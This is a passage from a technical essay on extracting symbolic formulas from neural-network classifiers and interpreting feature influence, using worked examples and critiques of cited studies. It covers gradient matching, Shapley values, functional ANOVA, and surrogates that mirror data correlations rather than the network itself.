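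Symbolic classification uses a hinge loss, which is zero for any input on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. Wetzel suggests that it found only three of the six rules because most inputs soon reach zero loss and stop contributing to the search, whereas in a gradient search every retained input has a gradient to match. The network may also smooth out noise in the labels, and a gradient search doesn't have to use any nodes for the threshold.

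Comparing against a search that fits formulas to the network's logits would have been more informative. In experiment 1, the logit was almost a linear function of x₁² + 2x₂², so ordinary symbolic regression on the logit might have found the same formula. The experiments show that gradient matching can work, but not how often it succeeds where fitting the logit fails.

Knowing the correct rule also made it easier to choose a formula from the Pareto front. Wetzel reports the formula closest to the known rule, usually at the point where the error fell most steeply. In experiment 5, however, the correct formula lay on a flat stretch of the front, and an analyst who didn't know the rule could easily have missed it.

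### The failed division

In experiment 6, the search returned a difference instead of a ratio. Wetzel thinks the search probably found a Taylor approximation, 1/(1 + x) ≈ 1 − x, and dropped the constants because they don't affect gradients.

A simpler explanation is that the ratio and the difference produce identical labels for every input, apart from the noise. The denominator is a sum of squares, so the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when x₁x₂ exceeds the denominator, and the difference is positive under the same condition.

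The ratio and the difference still order the inputs differently. If x₁x₂ is 8 and the denominator is 4, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 4. If x₁x₂ is 3 and the denominator is 1, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 2. The labels do not determine which of these inputs should have the higher logit, so the network could have learned either quantity, or something in between. The formula may therefore describe the network correctly even though it differs from the expression that generated the data. Comparing the logits with both quantities would help show which the network learned, and Wetzel made such a comparison in a seventh experiment, with correlated features.

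### Restoring the threshold and the probabilities

The formulas g, 5g and g³ − 1 all have the same gradient directions. A gradient search therefore cannot recover the threshold at which the predicted class changes, or how to convert the formula's value into a probability. It can recover the ratios between slopes. At the point (1, 1), for example, the ellipse network's logit rises twice as fast with x₂ as with x₁. Because the loss penalises opposite directions, a higher value of the formula also means a higher logit.

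To recover the threshold and the probabilities, the analyst calculates g for each input and fits a curve to the network's logit as a function of g. If the logit is g³ − 1, the three points in the first table give the (g, logit) pairs (1, 0), (1.5, 2.4) and (3, 26). The curve crosses zero at the threshold, g = 1, and applying the sigmoid to the curve gives the probabilities.

Wetzel considers this a minor task compared with finding g. It is also a useful check, because if the logit is a function of the formula, all the pairs lie on one curve. In the example with the forty-hour week, they would lie on two curves, one for people who work less than forty hours and one for people who work more.

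Until someone fits this curve, the formula cannot take the network's place, as the formulas from Tan and colleagues' SymTorch can.

Two-stage search was used before it was applied to classifiers. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) sought a formula for a table of data and trained a network mainly to obtain gradients. They looked for a simpler function whose gradient was proportional to the network's, then for a one-variable function that maps its output to the target value. Their loss uses 1 − |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the two gradients, so it also accepts gradients that point in opposite directions.

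Neither version can learn anything from the gradient when there is only one feature. The gradient scaled to length 1 is then either +1 or −1, so all increasing functions have the same scaled gradient.

### Why categories break the assumptions

One-hot encoded records are isolated points, so the domain isn't connected. Any path between two records passes through inputs that aren't in the network's training data, such as a value of 0.4 for "married".

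The slopes at the records can be misleading when an input is a category coded as 0 or 1. Suppose the part of the logit that depends on marriage is 3x² − 2x, where x is 1 for married people. Changing x from 0 to 1 raises the logit by 1, but the slope at x = 0 is −2, so gradient matching would favour formulas in which marriage lowers the logit of unmarried people. Another network, with x in place of 3x² − 2x, would give the same probability for every real record but have a slope of +1. For categories, it is safer to use differences between the network's outputs, as Zamuner and De Los Rios do.

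Gradients may still be partly useful for datasets that mix categories and numbers. Udrescu and colleagues test whether some features affect the output only through a single combined quantity. If they do, the gradient with respect to those features keeps the same direction when the other features change. An analyst could apply this test to age and weekly hours within each occupation. If the direction for a given age and number of hours is the same in every occupation, one formula could combine age and hours for all occupations.

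### Neurons inside the network

The argument does not depend on f being a logit, so the same search can be used to look for a formula for a hidden neuron. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (Patel and Wetzel, 2024) applies this search to Siamese networks, which learn to give inputs similar outputs if they belong together and different outputs otherwise.

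In some of Patel and Wetzel's experiments, inputs belonged together if they were positions and velocities of the same simulated particle at different times. To recognise such pairs, the network has to compute something that stays constant as the particle moves, such as its energy. They ran twelve experiments with physical systems and matrices, and report that all the formulas they found match the known quantities. The table gives four of them.

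| Known quantity | Formula found |
|---|---|
| Trace of a 4×4 matrix, A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ + A₄₄ | the same, from 16 inputs |
| Determinant of a 2×2 matrix, A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| Energy, v²/2 + x²/2 + x⁴/4 | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Energy, v²/2 + x²/2 + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |

Both energies are doubled, which does not change the gradient directions. In the last row, the factor of 2 has moved inside the exponential, where the exact constant would be 1.693. The determinant has the opposite sign, as did the quantities in four other experiments. The sign does not matter in a Siamese network, because training depends only on the distances between outputs, which stay the same if every output changes sign.

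The method explains one neuron at a time, so it misses anything a network stores across several neurons. Each of these Siamese networks had only one neuron in the layer under study. When the networks learned the trace of a matrix but not its determinant, Patel and Wetzel trained again on groups of matrices with equal traces, which forced the networks to use the determinant.

As in the classifier experiments, knowing the correct formulas helped. Some networks had learned only a polynomial approximation of the intended quantity, so Patel and Wetzel widened the range of the training data. They also selected the formula on each Pareto front that was closest to the known one. For the energy with the x⁴ term, the front also contained a formula with exp(x²), whose expansion agrees with the correct energy up to the fourth power of x. A scientist looking for an unknown law would have had to choose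 between the two without knowing which was right.

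## Reading a feature's influence off a formula

Once an analyst has a formula for the logit, by whichever method, ordinary algebra is enough to work out each feature's influence. But "influence" has several meanings, and they give different numbers. Take a new invented formula for an income network:

z = −2 + 0.4E + 0.05H + 0.01EH

Here E is years of education beyond twelve and H is weekly hours above forty. The results below are exact for this formula, but they apply to the network only as far as the formula approximates it.

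### Odds ratios and slopes

Collecting the terms that contain E shows that an extra year of education adds 0.4 + 0.01H to the logit. That is 0.4 for someone who works forty hours a week and 0.5 for someone who works fifty. Exponentiating these numbers gives the odds ratios: an extra year multiplies the odds by 1.49 at forty hours and by 1.65 at fifty, whatever the person's education.

The effect on the probability p does vary with education, because the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit:

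slope of p in E = p(1 − p) · (0.4 + 0.01H)

| Education (years) | Hours per week | Probability | Odds ratio for one more year | Slope of the probability | Actual change from one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 0.12 | 1.49 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 50 | 0.18 | 1.65 | 0.075 | 0.087 |
| 16 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.096 | 0.099 |
| 16 | 50 | 0.62 | 1.65 | 0.118 | 0.109 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.77 | 1.49 | 0.071 | 0.063 |
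| 20 | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

The last two columns differ because a slope describes a very small change, and the curve bends over a whole year. The actual change is usually the better figure to report for features that come in whole units, and the only sensible one for yes-or-no features.

The coefficient of EH is positive, so on the logit scale an extra year of education always adds more for someone with longer hours. On the probability scale this holds at twelve and sixteen years of education but reverses at twenty, where the extra year adds 6.3 percentage points at forty hours and only 2.8 at fifty. A claim that two features interact is therefore incomplete without the scale. *Consumer response to media information*, a study of warnings about grapefruit and medicines, repeats a standard caution from econometrics that the sign of an interaction term need not match the sign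 of the interaction in the probability. It plots predicted probabilities instead, which seems the safest approach.

With more than two classes, the sign of a single coefficient may not show whether a feature raises or lowers a class's probability. Suppose three classes have equal probabilities, and one more unit of a feature changes their logits by 0, −0.1 and −2. The second class has a negative coefficient, but its probability rises from 0.33 to 0.44 because the third class's logit falls much further. As a feature increases, a class's probability starts to rise if its logit's slope is above the average slope of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. Here that average is −0.7, below the second class's slope of −0.1.

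### Average effects

If the six people in the table represent six equally large groups, the average effect of an extra year is the mean of the last column, 7.2 percentage points. A common shortcut calculates the effect for one person with average features, here sixteen years and forty-five hours. This gives a higher figure, 11.0 points, because that person is on the steepest part of the curve and most of the six are not.

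Odds ratios are even less intuitive, because the population's odds ratio can be lower than that of every person in it. If everyone gained a year, the average probability would rise from 0.503 to 0.575, which multiplies the population's odds by only 1.34, less than any individual's odds ratio. *Hospital-level associations with 30-day patient mortality after cardiac surgery*, a statistics tutorial, makes a related distinction between odds ratios that compare patients within one hospital and odds ratios for the population as a whole, which are both legitimate but not interchangeable.

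A signed average can also hide the influence of a feature that raises the probability for half the population and lowers it for the rest. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, avoid this by averaging the absolute values of the slopes, but this loses the direction of the influence. They compared explanation methods on regression models of 100 physics equations and found that such slopes and Shapley values were the most robust. Slopes are especially convenient for symbolic regression because a program can differentiate the formula automatically.

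*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) describes a broader average, which Gelman and Pardoe proposed in 2007, over different values of the model's parameters as well as different people. An analyst with several formulas that fit almost equally well could likewise average over the formulas, though it would be worth reporting how much their results differ.

### Shapley values

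Slopes describe what would happen if a feature changed, while Shapley values divide a prediction the formula has already made among the features. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among players. Here the gain is the difference between one person's logit and the average logit. The calculation sets the features to the person's values one at a time, records how much each step changes the expected logit, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

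If the logit is linear, with weights wᵢ, the order makes no difference. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the result for features altered independently of one another:

Shapley value of feature i = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

This is also how far the logit would fall if someone reset the feature to its average. The values would be different if correlated features shifted with it. Without its last term, the income formula would be linear, and for the person with twenty years of education and fifty hours, education would contribute 0.4 × (8 − 4) = 1.6 and hours 0.05 × (10 − 5) = 0.25.

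With the EH term included, the order matters. The average logit of the six people is 0.05, and this person's is 2.5.

| Order | Contribution of education | Contribution of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Education first | 1.80 | 0.65 |
| Hours first | 2.00 | 0.45 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.90 | 0.55 |

The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, but a formula makes it unnecessary to go through them. *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* (2023) derives an exact expression for formulas with a product term for every pair of features. The computation needed for one feature's value grows only in proportion to the number of features.

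A feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the prediction. Someone with sixteen years of education and fifty hours has exactly average education, so education gets a value of zero, although one more year would add 0.5 to the logit. If the comparison group were people with twenty years of education, the value would be negative. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of dividing up a prediction depends on such assumptions, and that researchers should report the reference point with the numbers.

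### The same function with different coefficients

The 0.4 in the income formula is the effect of a year of education only for someone who works exactly forty hours, because that is where H equals zero. If we measure hours from thirty instead, the education coefficient falls to 0.3, but everyone's logit stays the same.

| Education counted from | Hours counted from | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 40 hours | −2 + 0.4E + 0.05H + 0.01EH |
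| 12 years | 30 hours | −2.5 + 0.3E + 0.05H + 0.01EH |
| 0 years | 0 hours | −4 − 0.07H + 0.01EH |
| 16 years | 45 hours | 0.05 + 0.45E + 0.09H + 0.01EH |

The third row uses raw units, as most datasets do. It has no separate education term, and its coefficient on hours is negative, even though longer hours raise the logit of anyone with more than seven years of schooling. This version is also the shortest, so a symbolic regression on the raw features would probably return it.

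Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give the general rule. If d is the coefficient of the product of two features, measuring one feature from a new starting point β adds d·β to the coefficient of the other. Only the product's coefficient stays the same whichever feature is shifted.

### Gauge fixing and functional ANOVA

The coefficients of one-hot encoded categories can similarly change without changing the function. *GaugeFixer*, which describes a software package, gives an example with one feature and two categories, A and B. A constant of 0 with coefficients of 0 for A and 2 for B is the same function as a constant of 1 with coefficients of −1 and 1. Every record has exactly one category, so we can subtract any amount from both coefficients and add it to the constant. Physicists call such changes gauge transformations, and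 they call choosing one version by convention "fixing the gauge".

This matters for the method of Zamuner and De Los Rios, which computes polynomials from networks and scores each feature by the sum of its squared coefficients. In the example with A and B, that score is 4 in the first version and 2 in the second. They fix the gauge by shifting the coefficients so that they average zero over each feature's categories. To do this, they subtract the row and column averages from each pair coefficient, add back the overall average, and move what they removed into the single terms and the constant.

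The table applies this to the income formula, treating twelve and sixteen years, and forty and fifty hours, as categories.

| Term | Relative to a reference record (12 years, 40 hours) | Averaging zero over the categories |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2 | −0.85 |
| 12 years; 16 years | 0; 1.6 | −0.9; 0.9 |
| 40 hours; 50 hours | 0; 0.5 | −0.35; 0.35 |
| 16 years together with 50 hours | 0.4 | 0.1 |

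Both columns add up to 0.5 for a person with sixteen years and fifty hours. In the first column, the constant is the logit of one chosen record, and each single term is the effect of one change to that record. In the second, the constant is the average over all combinations, and each single term is the difference between one category's average and that constant. This zero-sum convention weights every category equally, so an occupation with ten people counts as much as one with ten thousand.

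Strictly, the adjustment should start from the longest products, because each one contributes to all the shorter ones. Zamuner and De Los Rios adjusted only the single and pair terms, and report that longer terms usually make little difference.

*Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the convention affects the interpretation. The researchers fitted a formula with single and pair terms to measurements of how strongly about 160,000 variants of a protein bind to an antibody. Under the zero-sum convention, the natural protein scores 4.47 above the average variant, with 2.32 from single terms and 2.15 from pair terms. If the natural protein is instead the reference record, its single and pair terms are all zero and the constant equals its whole score.

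Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) extends the zero-sum idea to numerical features and unequal weights. The analyst chooses a distribution of inputs and requires every interaction term to average to zero over each of its features. Anything a main effect could express must then go into the main effect. For the six people, whose education and hours are unrelated, this gives the version that measures education from sixteen years and hours from forty-five.

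It also explains the Shapley values found earlier. For the person with twenty years and fifty hours, the main effects are 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 and 0.09 × 5 = 0.45, and the interaction is 0.01 × 4 × 5 = 0.2. Each feature gets half of the interaction, which gives Shapley values of 1.9 and 0.55. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) sets out this connection in general. It distinguishes versions of functional ANOVA by how they treat the features left out of a term. One holds them at a fixed reference record, another averages them over the population, and a third lets them follow the correlations in the data.

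A feature's coefficient can be very different from its main effect. The exclusive-or formula from earlier, −4 + 8x₁ + 8x₂ − 16x₁x₂, equals −16(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), so when all four input combinations are equally common, both main effects are zero even though x₁ and x₂ each have a coefficient of 8.

Lengerich and colleagues found such discrepancies in models trained on real data. They trained additive models with interactions to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In a boosted-tree version, many raw main effects had the opposite sign from those in other additive models. Moving everything possible out of the interactions made the models agree much better without changing their predictions. In a model of California house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and the same procedure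 removed this error.

The choice of distribution remains a judgement. Lengerich and colleagues tried uniform weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two, and the strength of the main effects for COMPAS varied considerably with the choice. They would prefer the true distribution of the data, but nobody knows it exactly.

### A classifier made of power laws

Some formulas have a shape that makes influence particularly easy to calculate. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, train a classifier whose score for each class is a sum of terms such as

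α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ · …

ECSEL learns its formula from the labels and uses it as the classifier, so the formula does not explain any other network. In a study of online shopping, ECSEL's ranking of the features agreed closely with the rankings for two tree-based models, but only weakly with the ranking for a neural network trained on the same data. An analyst could fit the same kind of formula to a network's outputs, and the algebra would still hold.

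With a single term, multiplying a feature by q multiplies the score by q^β. The exponent is therefore the elasticity, the percentage change in the score for a 1% change in the feature. With several positive terms, the elasticity is the average of the exponents, weighted by each term's share of the score. Lumadjeng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented cancer score:

0.7 · size^1.6 · irregularity^0.8 + 0.5 · biomarker^1.8 · irregularity^0.4

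For a patient with a large tumour (size 3, biomarker 1, irregularity 2), the first term makes up 91% of the score, and the elasticity for size is 1.46. For a patient with size 1 and biomarker 3, the elasticity for size is 0.33. If some terms are negative, as in the formula for payment fraud, a term's share of the score can be below zero or above one, and the elasticity is no longer an average of the exponents.

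The shopping formula, fitted to 12,330 visits to an online shop, has one term with seven features. The largest exponent, 1.09, is on the ratio of page value to exit rate. Doubling this ratio multiplies the score by 2.13, but the effect on the odds of a purchase depends on the starting score. The odds grow by a factor of 1.8 if the score starts at 0.5 and by a factor of 9.6 if it starts at 2.

The formula has other complications that its exponents do not reveal.

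- Page value and exit rate also appear separately, so nobody can change page value alone while the ratio stays fixed.
- Lumadjeng and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 1 to 10. If a feature's lowest raw value is zero, going from 2 to 4 on the new scale means tripling the raw value.
- The score is always positive, so the sigmoid never returns a probability below one half, although only 15.5% of visits ended in a purchase. The formula can still separate buyers from non-buyers with a higher threshold (they use 0.559), but its output is not a realistic probability.

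### Common misreadings

The size of a coefficient depends on its feature's units, which people often overlook when they rank features by coefficient. In the original income formula, education has a coefficient eight times that of hours, but one is per year and the other per hour. Recording hours in minutes would make the ratio 480. It is fairer to take the main effects from the functional ANOVA version and multiply each slope by the feature's standard deviation. For the six people, this gives 1.47 for education and 0.45 for hours, a ratio of about three.

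Confusing probabilities with odds is at least as common, even in published research. An odds ratio above 1 means only that the feature raises the odds of the event, but *Groundnut spread likability, sensory properties, and intent to pay for quality certification* interprets it to mean that the event is more likely to happen than not. In the income formula, an extra year has an odds ratio of 1.49 for someone with twelve years and forty hours, yet the probability rises only from 0.12 to 0.17. The groundnut study helpfully prints changes in probability next to its odds ratios. Consumers who considered aroma very important had 5.99 times the odds of intending to pay for certification, but the change in probability was 0.14.

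The odds, the odds ratio and the relative risk are three different quantities, but *The Effect of the “Triple-Layer Medical Security” Policy on the Vulnerability*, a study of rural poverty in China, calls the odds, p/(1 − p), the "odds ratio or relative risk". For someone with sixteen years of education and forty hours, the odds are 0.67. One more year of education multiplies the odds by 1.49, which is the odds ratio, and the probability by 1.25, which is the relative risk. The odds ratio and relative risk are close only when the probabilities are small.

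Finally, a single number cannot describe the influence of a feature that interacts with another. Education's odds ratio is 1.49 only for people who work forty hours a week. The expression 0.4 + 0.01H is short enough to report in full. For readers who don't want algebra, a report can instead give the odds ratio at a few realistic values, which is 1.22 at twenty hours, 1.49 at forty and 1.82 at sixty.

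## When a formula describes the dataset and not the network

A formula can match a network's outputs fairly well on a dataset and still leave out the only feature the network uses. A hypothetical network with two features shows how this happens.

### A feature the network ignores

The network's logit is |x₁|. In the dataset, x₁ is −1 in a quarter of the records, 0 in half and 1 in the remaining quarter. The other feature, x₂, is either 0 or 1. For each value of x₁, x₂ equals |x₁| in 90% of the records, but the network does not use x₂.

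An analyst now fits a linear formula to the logit by least squares. The covariance between x₁ and the logit is zero, because the records with −1 cancel those with 1. For the same reason x₁ doesn't correlate with x₂, so it gets no weight. The covariance between x₂ and the logit is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the variance of x₂ is 0.25, which gives x₂ a coefficient of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. The result is

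z = 0.1 + 0.8x₂

| x₁ | x₂ | Share of records | Network's logit | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 | 0.9 |
| −1 or 1 | 0 | 5% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0.9 |

The squared error is 0.01 in 90% of the records and 0.81 in the rest, an average of 0.09. The variance of the logit is 0.25, so R² is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. A reader would wrongly conclude that x₂ drives the network's output and that x₁ has no effect.

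Shuffling the x₂ column gives each record the x₂ of a random record. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the formula's outputs change and no longer have any relation to them. The average squared error becomes the variance of the logit plus the variance of the formula, 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and R² falls to 1 − 0.41/0.25 = −0.64, which is worse than always predicting 0.5.

The linear formula relied on x₂ because it could not express |x₁| and x₂ was correlated with |x₁|. Adding an x₁² term solves the problem. Since x₁² equals |x₁| at −1, 0 and 1, the fit gives x₁² a coefficient of 1 and x₂ a coefficient of 0. Removing the correlation while keeping the formula linear helps much less. The linear formula fitted to the shuffled records is the constant 0.5, which no longer depends on x₂ but still misses the effect of x₁.

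The extra term works only because x₂ sometimes differs from |x₁|. If the two agreed in every record, the formulas x₂ and x₁² would both have an R² of 1, and a symbolic regression program would select x₂ because it has one node instead of three. After shuffling, the R² of x₂ would be −1. A program that favors short formulas to help the reader can therefore select a feature that the network ignores.

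### What a fitted formula has to reproduce

A logistic formula fitted by cross-entropy makes the same mistake, and the reason is general. If p is the network's probability for a record and q the formula's, the slope of the loss in the formula's logit is q − p, as before, and a small change in the weight wⱼ changes that logit in proportion to xⱼ. At the best fit, the slopes for each weight add up to zero over all the records:

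Σ (p − q)xⱼ = 0

The constant term adds the condition Σ (p − q) = 0. Together these conditions force the formula to reproduce the network's average probability and the covariance of that probability with every feature. (The least-squares formula meets the same conditions, with logits in place of probabilities.)

In the example, the network's probability is 0.50 when x₁ is 0 and 0.73 otherwise. Minimising cross-entropy gives z = 0.09 + 0.79x₂, almost the same formula as before. Its probabilities are 0.52 for records with x₂ = 0 and 0.71 for records with x₂ = 1. These equal the network's average probabilities in those two groups, so the formula satisfies every condition.

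A formula with ten features must meet eleven conditions, each an average over the whole fitting distribution. None of them concerns what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. As with least squares, these averages determine the network's own coefficients if its logit is linear and no feature is an exact combination of the others. Otherwise, the fit will use whichever features match the averages best.

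### Coefficients as records of correlations

Zamuner and De Los Rios apply the same reasoning to the network's training. Write y for the label, 1 or 0. They argue that once training with cross-entropy has converged,

Σ (y − p)xⱼ = 0

for every category, and likewise for every product of categories in the network's polynomial. The trained network would then reproduce all these correlations between inputs and labels in the training set.

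They connect this to the principle of maximum entropy from statistical physics. Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is, and for a single yes-or-no answer it is highest at 0.5. Many assignments of probabilities can reproduce a given list of correlations. The one with the highest entropy adds no further assumptions, and its logit is a sum with one coefficient for each correlation, the same form as the network's polynomial. On this reading, each coefficient is a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how strongly the probabilities must be adjusted to keep one correlation at its observed value.

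If the reading is right, it has an awkward consequence for surrogates. Suppose the analyst fits a logistic formula to the network's outputs on the training records. The formula reproduces the network's correlations with the features, and the network reproduces those of the labels, so

Σ (y − q)xⱼ = 0

But a logistic regression fitted directly to the labels must meet this same condition, which normally has only one solution. So the surrogate would be the formula the analyst would have got without querying the network.

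How close real networks come to this depends on a step that Zamuner and De Los Rios pass over quickly. Training doesn't adjust the polynomial's coefficients. It adjusts the weights, and each weight affects many coefficients. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss in one weight is a sum over all the coefficients:

slope in the weight = Σ (slope in the coefficient) × (effect of the weight on the coefficient)

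At convergence, the left side is zero for every weight. The terms on the right can be nonzero and still cancel, unless the weights can change each coefficient independently.

The cancellation appears in a very small network that must use the same weight for both features, so z = b + w(x₁ + x₂). The labels depend only on x₁, and all four combinations of features are equally common. Training to convergence gives b = −1.39 and w = 1.39.

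| x₁ | x₂ | Share of positive labels | Network's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The average of x₁ times the label is 0.40, while the average of x₁ times the network's probability is 0.325. For x₂, the averages are 0.25 and 0.325. Convergence here requires only that the label and network averages match when summed over the two features, and both sums are 0.65.

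Larger networks have more freedom, but often not enough to guarantee that every pair correlation matches. The digit network of Zamuner and De Los Rios has at most about 1.3 million weights. With 784 pixels and ten digits, the pair terms alone have about 2.8 million coefficients after gauge fixing removes the redundant ones, so these coefficients cannot all be set independently by adjusting the weights.

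Regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, breaks the condition more directly. For a logistic regression with the penalty λw² on each weight, the average of (y − p)xⱼ at convergence is 2λwⱼ instead of zero. Zamuner and De Los Rios used this kind of penalty in both of their experiments, with λ = 0.01. In a logistic regression, that would leave a mismatch of 0.02 for a weight of 1, and more for larger weights, which readers care about most. Stopping training early has a similar effect.

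A large, lightly regularised network may still match the single-feature correlations closely, in which case a logistic surrogate fitted to the training records will reveal little about the network. The polynomial that Zamuner and De Los Rios compute from the network doesn't have this problem. If the network ignores a feature, all of that feature's coefficients are zero, however strongly the feature correlates with the labels. However, it can be wrong to interpret the coefficients as records of correlations.

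The invented network with the logit |x₁| also shows why reproducing a network's correlations isn't enough to identify it. Among the records with x₂ = 1, the network returns 0.73 for nine-tenths and 0.50 for the rest, while the surrogate returns 0.71 for all of them. Both have the same correlations with x₁ and x₂, but only the surrogate is the maximum-entropy solution for those few correlations.

### Two products that predict the same label

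For his seventh experiment, Wetzel built a dataset in which two rules fit the labels equally well. Each record has four features. In one class, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ are both greater than 1, and in the other both are less than 1. The dataset leaves out every case in which one product is greater than 1 and the other is less than 1, so either product alone predicts the label, apart from some noise.

A symbolic search fitted to the labels returned x₁x₂. Wetzel also trained a network on the same labels and searched for a formula that matched its gradients, which gave x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The network's logit correlated very strongly with this sum, supporting the second formula. He describes the logit's correlation with either product alone as very low. He can only mean low by comparison, because two products with equal spread and no negative correlation between them each have a correlation of at least 0.71 with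 their sum.

The two formulas classify every record in the dataset the same way, because a threshold of 2 on the sum x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ separates the classes as well as a threshold of 1 on x₁x₂ alone. They can classify inputs outside the dataset differently. If x₁x₂ is 1.5 and x₃x₄ is 0.1, the formula fitted to the labels puts the input in the upper class, while the sum is 1.6, which puts it in the lower class.

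Wetzel presents the experiment as showing that replicating a network's output is different from interpreting the network. However, the search that returned x₁x₂ never used the network's outputs. The experiment compares fitting the labels with matching the gradients, and it shows that a formula fitted to labels can miss what a network uses. It doesn't test a formula fitted to the network's outputs.

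Such a formula might well have passed. If the search had fitted the logits, x₁x₂ alone could have explained as little as half of their variance, while the sum would have explained nearly all of it. Fitting the network's predicted classes would have been riskier, because x₁x₂ > 1 reproduces almost all of them on this dataset.

### One input out of seventy-three

Farina and Korotov (2025), in *Explaining Deep Network Classification of Matrices*, fitted a formula to a network's predicted classes. The network classifies matrices as monotone or not. A matrix is monotone if its inverse exists and has no negative entries. The network's 73 inputs are the 49 entries of a 7×7 matrix and 24 derived quantities, such as the real and imaginary parts of the eigenvalues. It was 99.0% accurate on 36,000 matrices, half of which were monotone.

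The researchers coded the network's answers as 1 for monotone and −1 for non-monotone, and ran PySR on a sample of 1,000 matrices. They allowed the four arithmetic operations and at most ten nodes. The recommended formula was

0.972 + 0.0331 / (1.5541 − |c₀|)

where |c₀| is the absolute value of the determinant. The other 72 inputs are missing. The formula ranked second uses only |c₁|, the size of another coefficient of the matrix's characteristic polynomial. Two formulas with no input in common can't both tell a reader which inputs the network uses.

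Farina and Korotov have better evidence that these two quantities matter. A decision tree fitted to the network's predicted classes could use all 73 inputs, but every split involved |c₀| or |c₁|. A new network trained on only these two was 95.1% accurate, but it made 1,772 errors, compared with 345 for the full network. The other inputs therefore carry information that the full network very probably uses. A formula limited to ten nodes could include little of that information.

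The importance of |c₀| also depends on the range of matrices used for training. When the researchers trained another network only on matrices with a small ratio |c₀/c₁|, a method that scores each input's contribution ranked |c₁| and the trace highest, and |c₀| fell far down the ranking. Individual matrix entries mattered more than before.

The formula itself is hard to rely on. Farina and Korotov simplify it to the rule that a matrix is monotone if |c₀| is below about 1.59. As printed, however, the formula is negative only when |c₀| is between 1.554 and 1.588, so it would call almost every matrix monotone. Even the simplified rule seems far too loose, since the decision tree never calls a matrix monotone if |c₀| is above 0.93. Farina and Korotov do not report the formula's fidelity, which could have exposed the problem.

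### Changing a feature and learning its value

A formula that replaces a feature the network uses with a correlated one can still describe conditional influence well, even if it misdescribes interventional influence. Conditional influence is how the network's expected output changes when someone learns a feature's value and the correlated features shift with it. Interventional influence is how the output changes when someone alters one feature and leaves the others as they are.

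In the worked example, changing x₂ never changes the logit, so its interventional influence is zero. But the expected logit is 0.9 given that x₂ is 1 and 0.1 given that it is 0. The difference, 0.8, is the coefficient of x₂ in the linear formula. The formula therefore correctly describes how x₂ predicts the network's output, but misrepresents how the network computes it.

Shapley values come in both versions. The record with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 has a logit of 1, compared with an average of 0.5. In the conditional version, learning x₂ first raises the expected logit to 0.9, which credits 0.4 to x₂ and leaves 0.1 for x₁. Learning x₁ first determines the logit, so x₁ gets the full 0.5 and x₂ gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.2 for x₂ and 0.3 for x₁.

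| Record | Network's logit | Interventional: x₁, x₂ | Conditional: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 0 | −0.5, 0 | −0.7, 0.2 |

In the second record, the network's logit is at its minimum, yet the conditional version credits x₂ with raising it. This is consistent with the definition, because x₂ = 1 makes a high logit more likely, but few readers would expect it in a list of reasons for a network's output. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

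Neither version describes causes in the world. Entering a higher number for education changes an income network's output, but that doesn't show how another year of schooling would affect a person's pay.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They illustrate the difference with health survey records of 25,535 people, which they used to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional Shapley value was zero. Its conditional value was substantial because it correlates with features the model does use, and the conditional values of those features shrank as a result.

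Giving credit to an unused feature can be helpful. If a bank removes a sensitive feature from its model, the model may still depend on it through correlated features, and conditional values would reveal this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find these correlated features.

A rejected loan applicant usually needs interventional Shapley values. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional and by conditional Shapley value, then reset up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was guaranteed, because a linear model's interventional values measure exactly the effect of these resets. The experiment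 still shows that applicants who follow the conditional ranking may work on changing features that the model hardly uses.

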